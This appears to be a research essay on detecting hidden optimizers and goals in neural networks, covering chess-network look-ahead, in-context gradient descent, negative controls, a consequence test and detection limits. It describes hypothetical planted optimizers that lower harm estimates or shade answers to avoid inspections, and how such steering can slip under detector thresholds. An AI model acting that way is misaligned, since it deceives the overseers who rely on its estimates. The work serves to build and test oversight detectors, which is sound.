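Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Researchers studied the network without this outside search. The network receives a position and, in a single pass through 15 layers, gives a probability for every legal move. It has about 109 million weights, far more than the Sokoban network. Its developers trained it to predict how often the outside search visited each move, and in that respect it resembles an inference network more than the Sokoban player does.

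Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether this network works out future moves. They chose puzzles that it solves but a weaker network finds hard. The network processes each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model processes words, so they could see where it stored information about a future move.

Their main method was activation patching. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that spoiled the winning move. They then ran the network on the original board but replaced the activations of one square with those from the changed board. If the network became much less likely to choose the winning move, that square's original activations held important information. In the middle layers, one of the most important squares was the one the player would move to after the opponent's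 reply, which is the third move counting both sides.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple probe that predicted this third move with 92 percent accuracy. They found an attention head, L12H12, that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Removing this one link had a surprisingly large effect on the network's choice.

A network can look ahead along one line of play without comparing it with others, and a forum reply, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, disputes that this network searches. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) offers some evidence that it does compare alternatives. Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which the network gave similar probabilities to two good first moves, A and B. Patching the square of the third move in the line starting with B often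 made the network more likely to play A. We would expect this if the value of a first move depends on where it leads.

Cruz also extended the probes to the seventh move, which is the player's fourth. Their accuracy was low, though still better than on a network with random weights, so this seems to be about the limit of the network's look-ahead. The results varied a lot between types of puzzle. L12H12 was most important when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, as in a recapture, and it mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. In other puzzles, including those in which the first three moves all went to different squares, patching single attention heads had little effect.

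Given this dependence on the pattern of moves, the network may have learned many specific patterns that each cover several moves, instead of one general method for looking ahead. Cruz admits that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The Sokoban evidence is stronger on this point because the researchers could trace how that network's weights build a new plan.

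### When the search finds the answer and the network rejects it

Even when a network looks ahead, the result may not decide its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the chess network's activations after each layer directly to the part that chooses a move. This shows roughly what the network would play if it stopped there. In many puzzles, this method produced the winning move at an earlier layer, but the network's final move was different. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under the same selection rules.

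An earlier layer could be right by luck, since every layer produces a guess. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on forgotten puzzles and got similar results. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. In 61.6 percent of forgotten puzzles, removing the single link in L12H12 affected the winning move more than removing that head's other 4,095 links together.

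A preference for safe play seems to override the winning move. The forgotten solutions often begin with a check or a capture, and 87.3 percent involve a sacrifice, but the network usually plays a quiet move. Later layers increasingly favor moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

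That figure doesn't mean that caution had suppressed a finished solution in every one of those puzzles, because the same change does more than uncover hidden answers. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before. Look-ahead also isn't always what puts the winning move on top. Sandmann and colleagues took forgotten puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still had the right move. Cutting the link in L12H12 removed that move from the top in only 29.9 percent of them, so other heads or simpler rules must often have supported it as well.

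When Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1 percent of its visits on the winning move, so the training target doesn't explain the forgetting. Such positions probably never came up in training, and a generally sensible preference for cautious moves carried over to cases where it was wrong.

### What an overridden search means for a detector

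A detector that looks for represented plans should flag the chess network on a forgotten puzzle, because the look-ahead is running, but a detector that judges the network by its move would find no sign of it. Both results are correct, because the first detector tests whether a search runs and the second tests whether the search determines the output. Experimenters need to decide which of these counts as a positive case before they score detectors on planted optimizers. They also have to check this on each kind of input, since the same network can follow its search in one position and override it in the next.

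Recording only a network's top move can also hide a link's effect. In one forgotten puzzle, cutting the L12H12 link lowered the probability of the winning move from 5.8 to 1.0 percent, a drop of 1.79 in log-odds, but the network's top move was wrong both before and after. Such shifts matter more in an inference network, because its probabilities are its output. A search too weak to change the most likely answer could still lower a harm estimate from 5.8 to 1.0 percent, which might be enough to get a dangerous answer past the guard.

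An overridden search can also regain control of the output. In the chess network, a modest change to the activations was enough. A hidden optimizer that is overridden by ordinary prediction on every test question might still determine the output on unusual questions, where ordinary prediction provides little guidance. So if testers disable a suspected search and the output doesn't change, they have learned only about the inputs they tested. Finding a search also doesn't guarantee that testers can predict what the network will do. In thousands of puzzles, the chess network didn't play the move its look-ahead recommended.

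### Interventions that overstate what they find

A large effect in a causal intervention may come partly from how researchers chose what to change. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show this for language models in *Whose Effect Is It?*. In a typical experiment, researchers run a model on a favorable movie review, replace some of its activations with those from an unfavorable review, and measure how far the model's answer moves from "great" toward "terrible". Replacing the whole state just before the output moves the answer exactly as far as replacing the review would.

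Researchers often want to know which part of the state carries the sentiment. Distributed alignment search learns a direction in the activations and copies only the component along it. In a small model with half a billion weights, this moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state. The larger effect may have a simpler explanation than the method isolating the sentiment especially well.

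Let Δ be the difference between the two states, and let w describe how strongly each activation pushes the answer toward "terrible". For small changes, copying the whole state moves the answer by w·Δ, while copying only the component along a direction d of length 1 moves it by

(w·d)(d·Δ).

Take w = (3, −1) and Δ = (1, 2). Copying both activations reproduces the network's own change of state and moves the answer by 3 − 2 = 1. Copying only the first moves it by 3, because this leaves out the second activation's effect of −2. Copying only the component along the most effective direction moves it by (w·Δ + |w||Δ|)/2, or about 4.04.

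The usual training objective for distributed alignment search keeps rewarding larger effects, so the method tends to find such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to target the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. With the usual objective, the method also produced effects at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect. A detector that trained an intervention to bring out a hidden goal as strongly as possible could similarly raise a false alarm by creating an influence that the network doesn't normally have. Reporting the effect of copying the whole state at the same place would help expose such false alarms.

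The results on games are less vulnerable, because researchers trained those probes to predict moves, not to change them. But in their 2024 experiments, Taufeeque and colleagues chose the strength of each intervention by trying several values. Sandmann and colleagues chose their steering strength by how many puzzles it solved, though they tested it on different puzzles. Such experiments show that a representation can control the network's moves, but they are weaker evidence of how much it does so in ordinary play. Patching in the chess network is better evidence of that, because it uses only activations the network computed on a similar board.

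A comparable check for the Sokoban network would copy its whole memory from a nearly identical level where it takes a different route. If this redirected the network less often than editing the box channels does, part of the 86.3 percent success rate would be due to the size of the edit rather than to the plan the network normally follows.

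## Which harmless computations look like an optimizer?

A network can contain a loop that improves a score at every step but only serves to estimate a probability. Exact Bayesian inference often requires too much computation, so statisticians turn it into an optimization problem, searching a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the true posterior. An inference network might learn to do the same. A detector of search would then flag the network even though it is doing what its developers wanted.

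### Inference as optimization

The best-known version of this approach is variational inference. Let x be the evidence, z the unknown quantity and q(z) a simple distribution that stands in for the posterior p(z | x). For any q,

log p(x) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ p(z | x)).

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is the average of log p(x, z) − log q(z) when z is drawn from q, so we can estimate it without knowing the posterior. The KL divergence measures how far q is from the posterior. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. The ELBO and this divergence add up to log p(x), which doesn't depend on q, so an algorithm that raises the ELBO by changing q, its belief about z, brings that belief closer to the posterior.

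For example, suppose z has the prior N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An instrument measures z with noise of variance 1 and shows y = 2. The prior and the reading are equally reliable, so the posterior mean is halfway between them, at 1. To find it by search, start with the guess m = 0 and reduce

J(m) = m²/2 + (2 − m)²/2,

which penalizes distance from both the prior mean and the reading. The gradient is 2m − 2, so a step of size 0.25 replaces m with 0.5m + 0.5.

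| Steps taken | m | J(m) | Divergence from the posterior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −3.27 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | −2.52 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 0.06 | −2.33 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.02 | 0.02 | −2.28 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2.27 |

In the last two columns, q is a normal distribution with mean m and the correct variance, 1/2. These columns add up to log p(y) = −2.27 in every row, apart from rounding.

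A network could carry out these steps one per layer, and a probe would find that the guess gets closer to the answer with each layer. Another network could skip the loop and output y/2, which is the same posterior mean. A third could compute J for the candidates 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 and output the candidate with the lowest J, which is again 1.

The network that compares candidates is clearly an optimizer. The layered loop is harder to classify, because it moves downhill on J without ever computing J. The network that outputs y/2 doesn't search.

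A detector that reports a search in the candidate-scoring network is correct, but its users would be wrong to conclude that the network has a goal of its own. The network can therefore serve as a positive control for a search detector and a negative control for a goal detector.

### Fitting a line inside a transformer

Trained transformers seem to do something similar. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) argued that transformers trained to solve many small regression problems learn to fit each new one by gradient descent in a single pass. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues extended the argument to transformers trained only to predict the next item in a sequence in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023). They call the process mesa-optimization, a term they take from Hubinger and colleagues.

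Their sequences consist of numbers that follow a hidden rule. The rule changes from one sequence to the next, so the network has to work it out from the items it has seen. In the simplest case, each number is Φ times the one before, and a natural way to estimate Φ is to minimize the squared error

L(Φ) = Σ ½ (next number − Φ × current number)².

For the sequence 1, 2, 4, the gradient at Φ = 0 is −(1·2 + 2·4) = −10, so a step of size 0.1 gives Φ = 1 and a prediction of 4 for the next term. Further steps would give predictions of 6, 7 and 7.5, approaching the correct answer of 8.

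An attention head can take the first step without any explicit calculus. It multiplies the current number, 4, by each earlier number and uses the results to weight the numbers that came next:

0.1 × [(4·1)·2 + (4·2)·4] = 4.

This is the same prediction. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that a linear attention head, which omits the usual normalization of attention weights, can always be set up to perform one such gradient step. When they trained one-layer networks of these heads, the networks learned almost exactly the parameters given in the proof.

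The evidence for deeper networks is less direct. Stacking the one-step construction doesn't produce ordinary gradient descent when each item can attend only to earlier ones, so von Oswald and colleagues describe another algorithm. In it, several layers transform the inputs so that a single gradient step lands close to the best fit. They trained some probes to decode these transformed inputs and others to decode the next item in the sequence. Both kinds became more accurate in later layers and with longer sequences.

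The probe for the next item is weak evidence for optimization, because any network that gradually works out its prediction should make the next item easier to read in later layers. The probe for transformed inputs is more specific to the proposed algorithm. The errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers also fell with sequence length almost exactly as they did for three and seven steps of the algorithm. This match is more impressive because the algorithm was tuned to predict well, not to imitate the transformers, although two different algorithms can have the same error curve.

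Other researchers disagree about which algorithm the networks run. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. In the example with the instrument, such a method would jump from 0 to 1 in a single step. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training produces one step of gradient descent under a certain condition on the data, but that in general it does not produce ordinary gradient descent. According to *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), it remains unclear whether claims about simplified models carry over to standard transformers trained end to end. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer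 that computes the least-squares answer from a formula, so a correct answer doesn't imply that a network is running a loop.

This dispute matters a lot for a detector that looks for gradient steps, but much less for safety, because the network is fitting a rule to numbers it has already received whether it does so in small steps, in one large step or with a formula.

The inner objective can still go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. When von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained networks ordinary regression examples, the networks paired each output with the next example's input as well as its own. With n examples, that adds n − 1 meaningless pairs to the data they fit. The researchers traced the error to the networks' tendency to link neighboring items, which had been useful on the training sequences. This is a small case of a learned objective that suits its training data but not a new task,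 and it only reduces accuracy.

The same paper's "mesa-layer" is a good control for goal detectors. It is designed to solve a least-squares problem exactly in one layer, so anyone who builds a network with it knows that the network contains an optimizer and what that optimizer minimizes. If a goal detector flags such a network, it is probably reacting to optimization.

### Networks whose correct answers are known

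A negative control for a hidden-goal detector should perform complicated computations without a hidden goal, ideally on tasks where experimenters can check every answer. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) describes such tasks, called Bayesian wind tunnels. The exact posterior is known at every step, and there are far too many possible cases for a network to memorize.

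In one task, a hidden rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. The network receives some of these pairs and predicts the output for a new input. After three pairs, 17 outputs remain, so the correct prediction gives each a probability of 1/17. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rules, and the network trained on only 100,000 of them.

Another task gives the network the rules of a random process with five hidden states, and the network must update its estimates about the process as observations arrive. A third task is a regression problem much like the one with the instrument, but with three unknown weights and six noisy examples.

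The matching task requires only elimination, so a detector that flags a network solving it has a serious problem. The hidden-state task requires the network to carry forward and revise a belief, which a detector could mistake for a plan. Regression is probably the hardest of the three for a detector, because a network might solve it with a real optimization loop.

Small transformers came within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits of the correct level of uncertainty. A network could match that level while spreading its probability over the wrong 17 outputs, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions. For new inputs in the matching task, the average total variation distance was 0.027, which means the network's probability for any given set of outputs was off by at most 2.7 percentage points on average.

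A bias that lowered a harm estimate from 3 percent to 1 percent would fit within that margin, and a bias confined to rare inputs would hardly affect the average. Agarwal and colleagues also say that their claim concerns the function from inputs to outputs, so a network that passes could be running a search. The better reason to treat these networks as free of hidden goals is that nothing in their training responded to their answers, so they had no outcome to influence. They are good candidates for negative controls, but they have not been proven free of hidden goals.

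Some networks without a hidden optimizer still represent competing candidates and a score for each. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of die rolls, where each sequence came from one of several biased dice. Each die had its own direction in the network's activations, and the network mixed these directions with weights that approximated the posterior probability of each die.

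Suppose there are two equally likely dice, a fair one and one that shows a six half the time. After two sixes, the probability of the loaded die is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/36) = 0.9.

If the rolls make it 90% likely that the die is loaded to land on six half the time, and 10% likely that it is fair, the network should give the loaded die's direction a weight of 0.9. It should then give another six a probability of 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/6, or about 0.47. A detector that looks for several candidates with a score for each could easily mistake this for a search over plans. But the scores measure how well each die explains the rolls, and the network averages the dice's predictions without having to choose a die.

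The networks could often still predict well on dice that were not in the training set, but they used a set of directions nearly perpendicular to the one they used for training dice. A detector calibrated only on training dice might flag this change as a hidden mode switching on. Negative controls should therefore include inputs from outside the training set as well as from within it.

The same statistical problem can be solved with or without an explicit optimizer. *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate many underlying rates from one count each, such as each driver's accident rate from last year's accidents. Most classical methods solve an optimization problem for every new set of counts. A transformer pretrained on simulated data can approximate the answer in one pass. Its layers might have learned to optimize, but testers can compare it with a classical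 method whose optimizer is explicit.

### A belief network written by hand

To know what an honest network computes, and not just what it outputs, experimenters can write its weights. Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, gives explicit weights for a transformer that performs belief propagation, a method in which linked yes-or-no claims repeatedly pass their probabilities to their neighbors. Attention collects the messages and the feed-forward block combines them. Two independent messages m₀ and m₁ give

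m₀m₁ / [m₀m₁ + (1 − m₀)(1 − m₁)].

If both messages are 0.8, for instance, the new belief is 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. When the links form a tree, the beliefs are exactly right after enough rounds for messages to cross it. If the links form loops, the same evidence can reach a claim by several routes and count more than once, and the beliefs may never settle. As Coppola notes, beliefs that do settle minimize the Bethe free energy, which is, roughly, an approximation of the negative ELBO.

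The construction is a demanding test for a goal detector. On a tree, its update rule is a fixed calculation that ends with the right answer. On a graph with loops, we can describe the same rule as an optimizer of a score. The detector should flag neither case. If it flags only the graph with loops, it is probably reacting to beliefs that take several rounds to settle.

Coppola reports checking the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The construction uses sigmoid units instead of the ReLU units common in other networks, so some detectors may need adjusting. Experimenters can check a small tree themselves by listing every combination of claims, calculating the exact probabilities, and comparing them with the network's.

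The paper also claims, much more broadly, that every sigmoid transformer, with any weights, performs a weighted form of belief propagation. Even if this is correct, it would not help to classify networks, because it would apply equally to sigmoid transformers with and without a planted optimizer.

### Where planning and inference share equations

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) shows why a detector may fail even if it looks for the equations of planning. Control as inference adds an imaginary observation, "this step was optimal", to each step of a task. It sets the probability of that observation to exp(r), where r is the reward for the step and is never above zero. It then infers which actions were likely, given that every step was optimal.

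Suppose a courier can take either of two routes, with total rewards of −1 and −3. If both routes were equally likely beforehand and their outcomes are deterministic, their posterior probabilities are proportional to exp(−1) and exp(−3), or about 88 and 12 percent. Multiplying the rewards by ten moves nearly all the probability to the better route, so inference becomes ordinary planning.

To calculate such probabilities in a longer task, inference works backward from the end. It gives each state s a message, which is the probability that every later step will be optimal. If V(s) is the logarithm of this message and Q(s, a) is the corresponding quantity for taking action a in that state, then, up to a constant,

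Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(next state), and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over the available actions. These are the equations a planner uses to value states and actions, except that a soft maximum replaces the usual hard one.

A network that only does inference might still need to estimate the value of states. For example, to infer which route a courier probably took, given that the parcel arrived on time, the network may have to compute how likely each route was to get it there on time. A probe for the value of a state could then read the value function V accurately, even though the network has no preference about when the parcel arrives.

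Chance seems to offer a way to separate the two. Suppose a safe route has a reward of −3, while a risky one has a reward of 0 one time in ten and −10 otherwise. The risky route averages −9, so a planner should take the safe one. But conditioning on success favors the risky route, because

0.1 × exp(0) + 0.9 × exp(−10) ≈ 0.10,

which is larger than exp(−3) ≈ 0.05. The posterior probability of the risky route is therefore about two-thirds. This is a sensible answer to the question of what happened, since a success may well have been a lucky gamble, but it is terrible advice.

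Levine corrects this by requiring the inferred world to follow the real probabilities, so success can't count as evidence of good luck. The safe route then gets more than 99 percent of the probability. But the corrected method is itself a form of variational inference. The plan takes the place of q, and maximizing its expected reward plus a bonus for randomness amounts to maximizing an ELBO. So a network that avoids foolish gambles could still be using the mathematics of inference.

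Not every planning problem is easy to treat as probabilistic inference. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) proposes a modification to handle the statistical side of learning to control an unknown system. But planning and inference overlap enough that you can't tell from a computation's form whether it serves a goal.

### Beliefs about evidence, or influence over outcomes

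Looking at what a computation's score depends on is more informative. In the variational identity, log p(x) is constant while the evidence is fixed, so the ELBO can rise only if the belief improves. If the network can influence the evidence, the ELBO can also rise because the evidence becomes easier to predict.

In the instrument example, log p(y) is −2.27 for a reading of 2 but −1.27 for a reading of 0. Suppose the estimate the network outputs affects the next reading. If the network rated each possible output by the ELBO it expected to reach afterward, it would favor outputs that push the reading toward 0, and so would be acting to change the world even though its score measures only prediction.

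An accuracy objective is therefore harmless only if the network uses it to fit evidence that its answer can't affect. Bengio and colleagues make a related distinction between forecasting consequences and choosing outputs because of them.

This suggests a test that keeps the question and the evidence the same and changes only what will happen after each possible answer. With a reading of 2, the posterior mean is 1 whether the estimate is just filed or a high estimate triggers an inspection. Suppose a planted optimizer lowers its estimate to avoid inspections, by minimizing J(m) + 0.4m when they are possible. Its gradient steps then give 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, approaching 0.8. The loop that computes the posterior mean also halves the remaining distance with every step, so a detector that looks only at the shape of the loop couldn't tell the two apart. They can be distinguished by their answers,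 because only the optimizer's changes from 1 to 0.8 when inspections become possible.

Testers could also try this inside the network by replacing its representation of "a high estimate triggers an inspection" with the one for "nothing happens". An honest estimate should stay at 1, while the planted optimizer's should rise from 0.8 to 1.

The test can raise false alarms when the consequences of an answer are also evidence about the right answer. For example, if an inspector is waiting for the result, somebody may already suspect a problem, and an honest network should take that into account. Testers can reduce this risk by stating that a coin flip decided whether the estimate would trigger an inspection. They should also ask about facts that the answer can't change, because when a forecast of a bank run could help cause one, the honest forecast depends on who will see it.

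A changed answer doesn't prove there is a search either. A language model might give more cautious estimates when the stakes are high because people write that way. As with the steering predictor, reversing the consequence can help separate a habit from a goal. If a low estimate triggers the inspection, a network that avoids inspections should raise its estimate, while a merely cautious one may not.

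Misses are harder to deal with. The test can miss a hidden goal if the goal concerns something other than the inspections testers vary, or if the network detects that the inspection is imaginary. A network that always answers 0.8 would also pass, because its answer doesn't change. In a wind tunnel, testers could catch the error by comparing 0.8 with the exact posterior, but most questions people want an inference network to answer have no known posterior.

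### What false alarms cost

Even a fairly good detector can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose 1 in 10 networks contains an optimizer of the kind testers are looking for, and the detector has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. Among 1,000 networks, we would expect:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **100 networks with such an optimizer** | 90 | 10 |
| **900 networks without one** | 180 | 720 |

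Of the 270 flags, 90 are correct, or one in three. If just 1 in 100 networks contained such an optimizer, about one flag in 23 would be correct.

Raising the sensitivity to 1 would increase the share of flags that are correct only from 33 to 36 percent. Raising the specificity to 0.98 instead would increase it to 83 percent, because the detector would flag only 18 clean networks.

A specificity of 0.98 measured on image classifiers may be a poor guide to specificity on networks that run iterative inference. If the detector flagged half the clean networks of this kind, and all 900 clean networks were of this kind, it would raise 450 false alarms and only one flag in six would be correct. Testers therefore need to measure specificity on networks that do similar work to the ones they want to examine.

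They can also run the consequence test on every flagged network. If it caught 90 percent of the real cases and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others, 81 real cases and 18 false alarms would remain, so 82 percent of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes the two tests make their mistakes independently. If the same unusual inference causes false alarms in both, the second test will remove fewer of them.

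If developers discarded every flagged network in the original example, they would lose 180 clean networks to get rid of 90 with an optimizer. If the most accurate networks also run long inference loops, developers would tend to lose their best predictors. A less accurate Predictor could give worse harm estimates, which would weaken the guard that depends on them.

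## How strong must a planted optimizer be before a detector notices it?

A sensitivity of 0.9 means little until we know how strong the planted optimizers were. A detector might catch every search that looks ten moves ahead and miss every search that looks two moves ahead, so its sensitivity would depend mostly on how many of each the experimenters built. They can avoid this by planting the same optimizer at several strengths and reporting the sensitivity at each.

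Experimenters vary one measure of the optimizer's strength, such as search depth, and build a batch of networks at each level, including zero. They set the detector's threshold so that it flags, say, 5 percent of the clean networks in the zero batch. They then run it on the other batches at the same threshold and plot the share flagged against strength. The detector's limit of detection is the weakest planted optimizer it catches 95 percent of the time.

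The false-alarm rate must be held constant because lowering a detector's threshold raises its detection rate. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) found an example of this in image classifiers, reported in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. They planted backdoors, hidden rules that make a classifier give the attacker's chosen label whenever a small trigger pattern appears. With a lenient threshold, a detector called BTI-DBF caught one kind of backdoor in 72 percent of trials, but it also flagged every clean model. With a stricter threshold, it caught the backdoor in 12 percent of trials and still raised false alarms in 60 percent of trials on clean models.

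### Borrowing from the chemistry laboratory

The limit of detection comes from analytical chemistry, where it means the smallest amount of a substance that a test can reliably tell from none. Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, describe a standard way to find it. The laboratory measures blank samples many times and calculates a limit of blank, which only 5 percent of blanks should exceed. It then measures samples with a small known amount and finds how high their average must be for 95 percent of them to exceed that limit:

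limit of blank = mean of blanks + 1.645 × SD of blanks

limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × SD of low samples

SD is the standard deviation, and the factor 1.645 assumes that the measurements follow a normal distribution.

Suppose a detector's scores average 0.20 with an SD of 0.05 on clean networks, and have an SD of 0.08 on networks with weak planted optimizers. The limit of blank is then 0.28 and the limit of detection is 0.41. If networks with a two-move search average 0.33 and networks with a three-move search average 0.45, the detector can reliably catch the three-move search but not the two-move one.

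An older shortcut measured only blanks and set the detection limit two SDs above their mean. Armbruster and Pry object that this doesn't show that a weak sample produces any signal, and they quote a description of the method as defining "only the ability to measure nothing". The same objection applies to a detector tested only on clean networks.

The formulas need a numerical score, and some detectors answer only yes or no. *A Basic Guide to Real Time PCR in Microbial Diagnostics* describes the same problem with tests that copy genetic material until there is enough to see, because at low concentrations the copying either works or fails. Laboratories then fit a curve to the share of positive results. For example, *Simultaneous detection of human norovirus GI, GII and SARS-CoV-2* reports 16 tests at each of eight dilutions, from 1 in 400 to 1 in 200,000, and fits

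share detected = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁x)),

where x is the base-2 logarithm of the concentration. The limit of detection is the concentration at which the curve reaches 95 percent. For planted optimizers, x could be the logarithm of the search depth.

A detection limit depends on both the detector and the target. According to *Field-validated multiplex RT-qPCR for simultaneous detection of bovine respiratory syncytial virus*, a test for two cattle viruses has a limit of about 164 genome copies for one virus and 359 for the other. A detector of planted search could likewise have different limits for best-first and depth-first search.

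Chemists also define a limit of quantitation, the smallest amount a test can measure to a required accuracy. It is never lower than the limit of detection and can be much higher. A goal detector has a similar pair of limits, since it can notice that a network pursues a goal with a weaker optimizer than it needs to identify that goal.

How low a detection limit needs to be depends on the smallest amount that matters. Armbruster and Pry note that doctors act on glucose and cholesterol at levels far above the lowest that laboratories can detect, so the exact limits for those tests rarely affect treatment. Nobody has shown that a harmful optimizer's strength would be that far above a detector's limit.

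### What counts as strength

An optimizer's strength could mean how many moves ahead it looks, how many options it considers at each move, how many rounds of improvement it runs, how much it influences the output, or how often it acts.

Different measures of an optimizer's strength can rank the same two searches differently. A search two moves deep with 32 options per move has 1,024 possible endings, and so does a search ten moves deep with two options per move. A probe for distant moves should do better on the deep search, but a detector that looks for many rival options at once might do better on the broad one.

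Depth can also increase with hardly any more computation. In the path-merging transformers that Saparov and colleagues studied, looking 16 steps ahead may take only one more layer than looking 8 steps ahead. They measure a question's difficulty by its lookahead, which is the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong one, whichever is shorter, because a network can find the right first move either by reaching the goal or by ruling out everything else. Experimenters can set the lookahead exactly when they generate a graph, so they could test one network at many levels without retraining it. But path-merging covers every node at once, so these networks might do nearly the same search for an easy question as for a hard one. The detector's readings could then stay flat while the supposed strength went up.

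The same difficulty arises in the Sokoban network, which was trained. Taufeeque and colleagues measured how many more levels it solved when given eight extra steps of computation. As training continued, this benefit grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, so the choice of levels determines which saved version of the network looks like the stronger planner. The benefit also didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve a level. Experimenters therefore can't assume that levels requiring a lot of search by an ordinary program also require a lot by the network.

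The optimizer's influence on the network's output is also a separate quantity, since a network can run a full search and then override the result, as the chess network did in the forgotten puzzles. Experimenters should vary one quantity at a time and label the plot's axis with it.

### Weakening the random-walk predictor

The steering predictor outputs 3/4 to the left of its target g, 1/2 at g, and 1/4 to the right. We can weaken it by changing 3/4 to 1/2 + d and 1/4 to 1/2 − d, with d anywhere from 0 to 1/4. In the world that Bengio and colleagues describe, it passes a calibration check for every d in this range.

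Let π(0) be the long-run share of time that z spends at g. The calculation that gave 1/3 for the full-strength predictor now gives the position next to g a share of π(0)/(1 + 2d), and each position further out (1 − 2d)/(1 + 2d) times the share of the one before. The positions on each side add up to π(0)/(4d), so

π(0) = 2d / (1 + 2d).

This is 1/3 at d = 0.25 and 1/11 at d = 0.05. The same shares give an average distance from g of 1/(4d), which is 1 step at d = 0.25 and 5 steps at d = 0.05.

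Now suppose an observer knows g, watches z, and wants to tell this predictor from one that makes z move like a fair coin. Each step toward g multiplies the likelihood ratio in favor of steering by 1 + 2d, and each step away multiplies it by 1 − 2d. If the predictor is steering, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

(1/2 + d) ln(1 + 2d) + (1/2 − d) ln(1 − 2d) ≈ 2d²

per step. The expected log-likelihood ratio reaches ln 20, or odds of 20 to 1 if both explanations were equally likely beforehand, after about 23 steps at d = 0.25 and about 600 at d = 0.05. A fifth of the bias takes about 26 times as long to notice. These counts leave out steps that start at g, which tell the observer nothing. Including them raises the figures to about 34 and 658.

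An average of 20 to 1 doesn't guarantee a 95 percent chance of detection, because the ratio often falls short of its average. To find the limit of detection, let the observer flag the predictor if z steps toward g more often than a fair coin would 95 percent of the time. Over n steps, the number of steps toward g has an SD of about √n/2, and steering adds nd to its mean. Catching 95 percent of steering predictors requires nd to be twice 1.645 SDs, so

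d ≈ 1.645 / √n.

This has the same structure as the chemists' formula, with one margin for the blanks and one for the weak samples. Halving the limit takes four times as many steps. With 1,000 informative steps, the limit is about 0.052.

| Bias d | Long-run share of time at g | Average distance from g | Steps to average odds of 20 to 1 | Flagged after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 1 | 23 | over 99.9% |
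| 0.10 | 1/6 | 2.5 | 149 | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 1/11 | 5 | 600 | 94% |
| 0.03 | 3/53 | 8.3 | 1,660 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 1/51 | 25 | 15,000 | 16% |
| 0 | – | no limit | never | 5% |

The last column is a detection curve. A bias that this test usually misses can still determine where z ends up. At d = 0.01, the test misses the predictor 84 percent of the time, but in the long run z stays an average of 25 steps from g. Without steering, z would eventually wander arbitrarily far from g.

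A tester who can read the forecasts doesn't have to wait for z to move, since 0.55 is visibly different from 0.5. But even clean trained networks make errors. If clean forecasts have random errors with an SD of 0.02, the detection limit from a single forecast is 2 × 1.645 × 0.02, or about 0.066. Averaging the apparent push toward g over 100 positions would lower the limit to about 0.007, provided the errors at different positions are independent. Averaging helps much less if a clean network tends to make the same error everywhere on one side of g.

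A predictor that steers only occasionally is also easier to detect than one with the same average influence that steers constantly, if the observer knows when it is active. Suppose a predictor steers with d = 0.25 on a random fifth of steps and announces 1/2 on the others. Someone who watches only z can't tell it from a predictor with a constant bias of 0.05, and needs about 600 steps to reach the same odds. Someone who knows which steps are active needs about 23 of them, or about 115 steps in total.

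### When nobody knows the target

An observer who doesn't know g can calculate the likelihood ratio for each candidate position and average them. If 100 positions are equally plausible, the true target's ratio is divided by 100 in that average, so it must reach 2,000 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. That takes about 58 steps at d = 0.25 and about 1,520 at d = 0.05. These are upper estimates, since positions near the target also gain support.

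Even a list of a million candidates would raise the figures only to about 129 and 3,360, because they grow with the logarithm of the list's length. Leaving the true goal off the list is a bigger problem, because watching z for longer won't make up for it.

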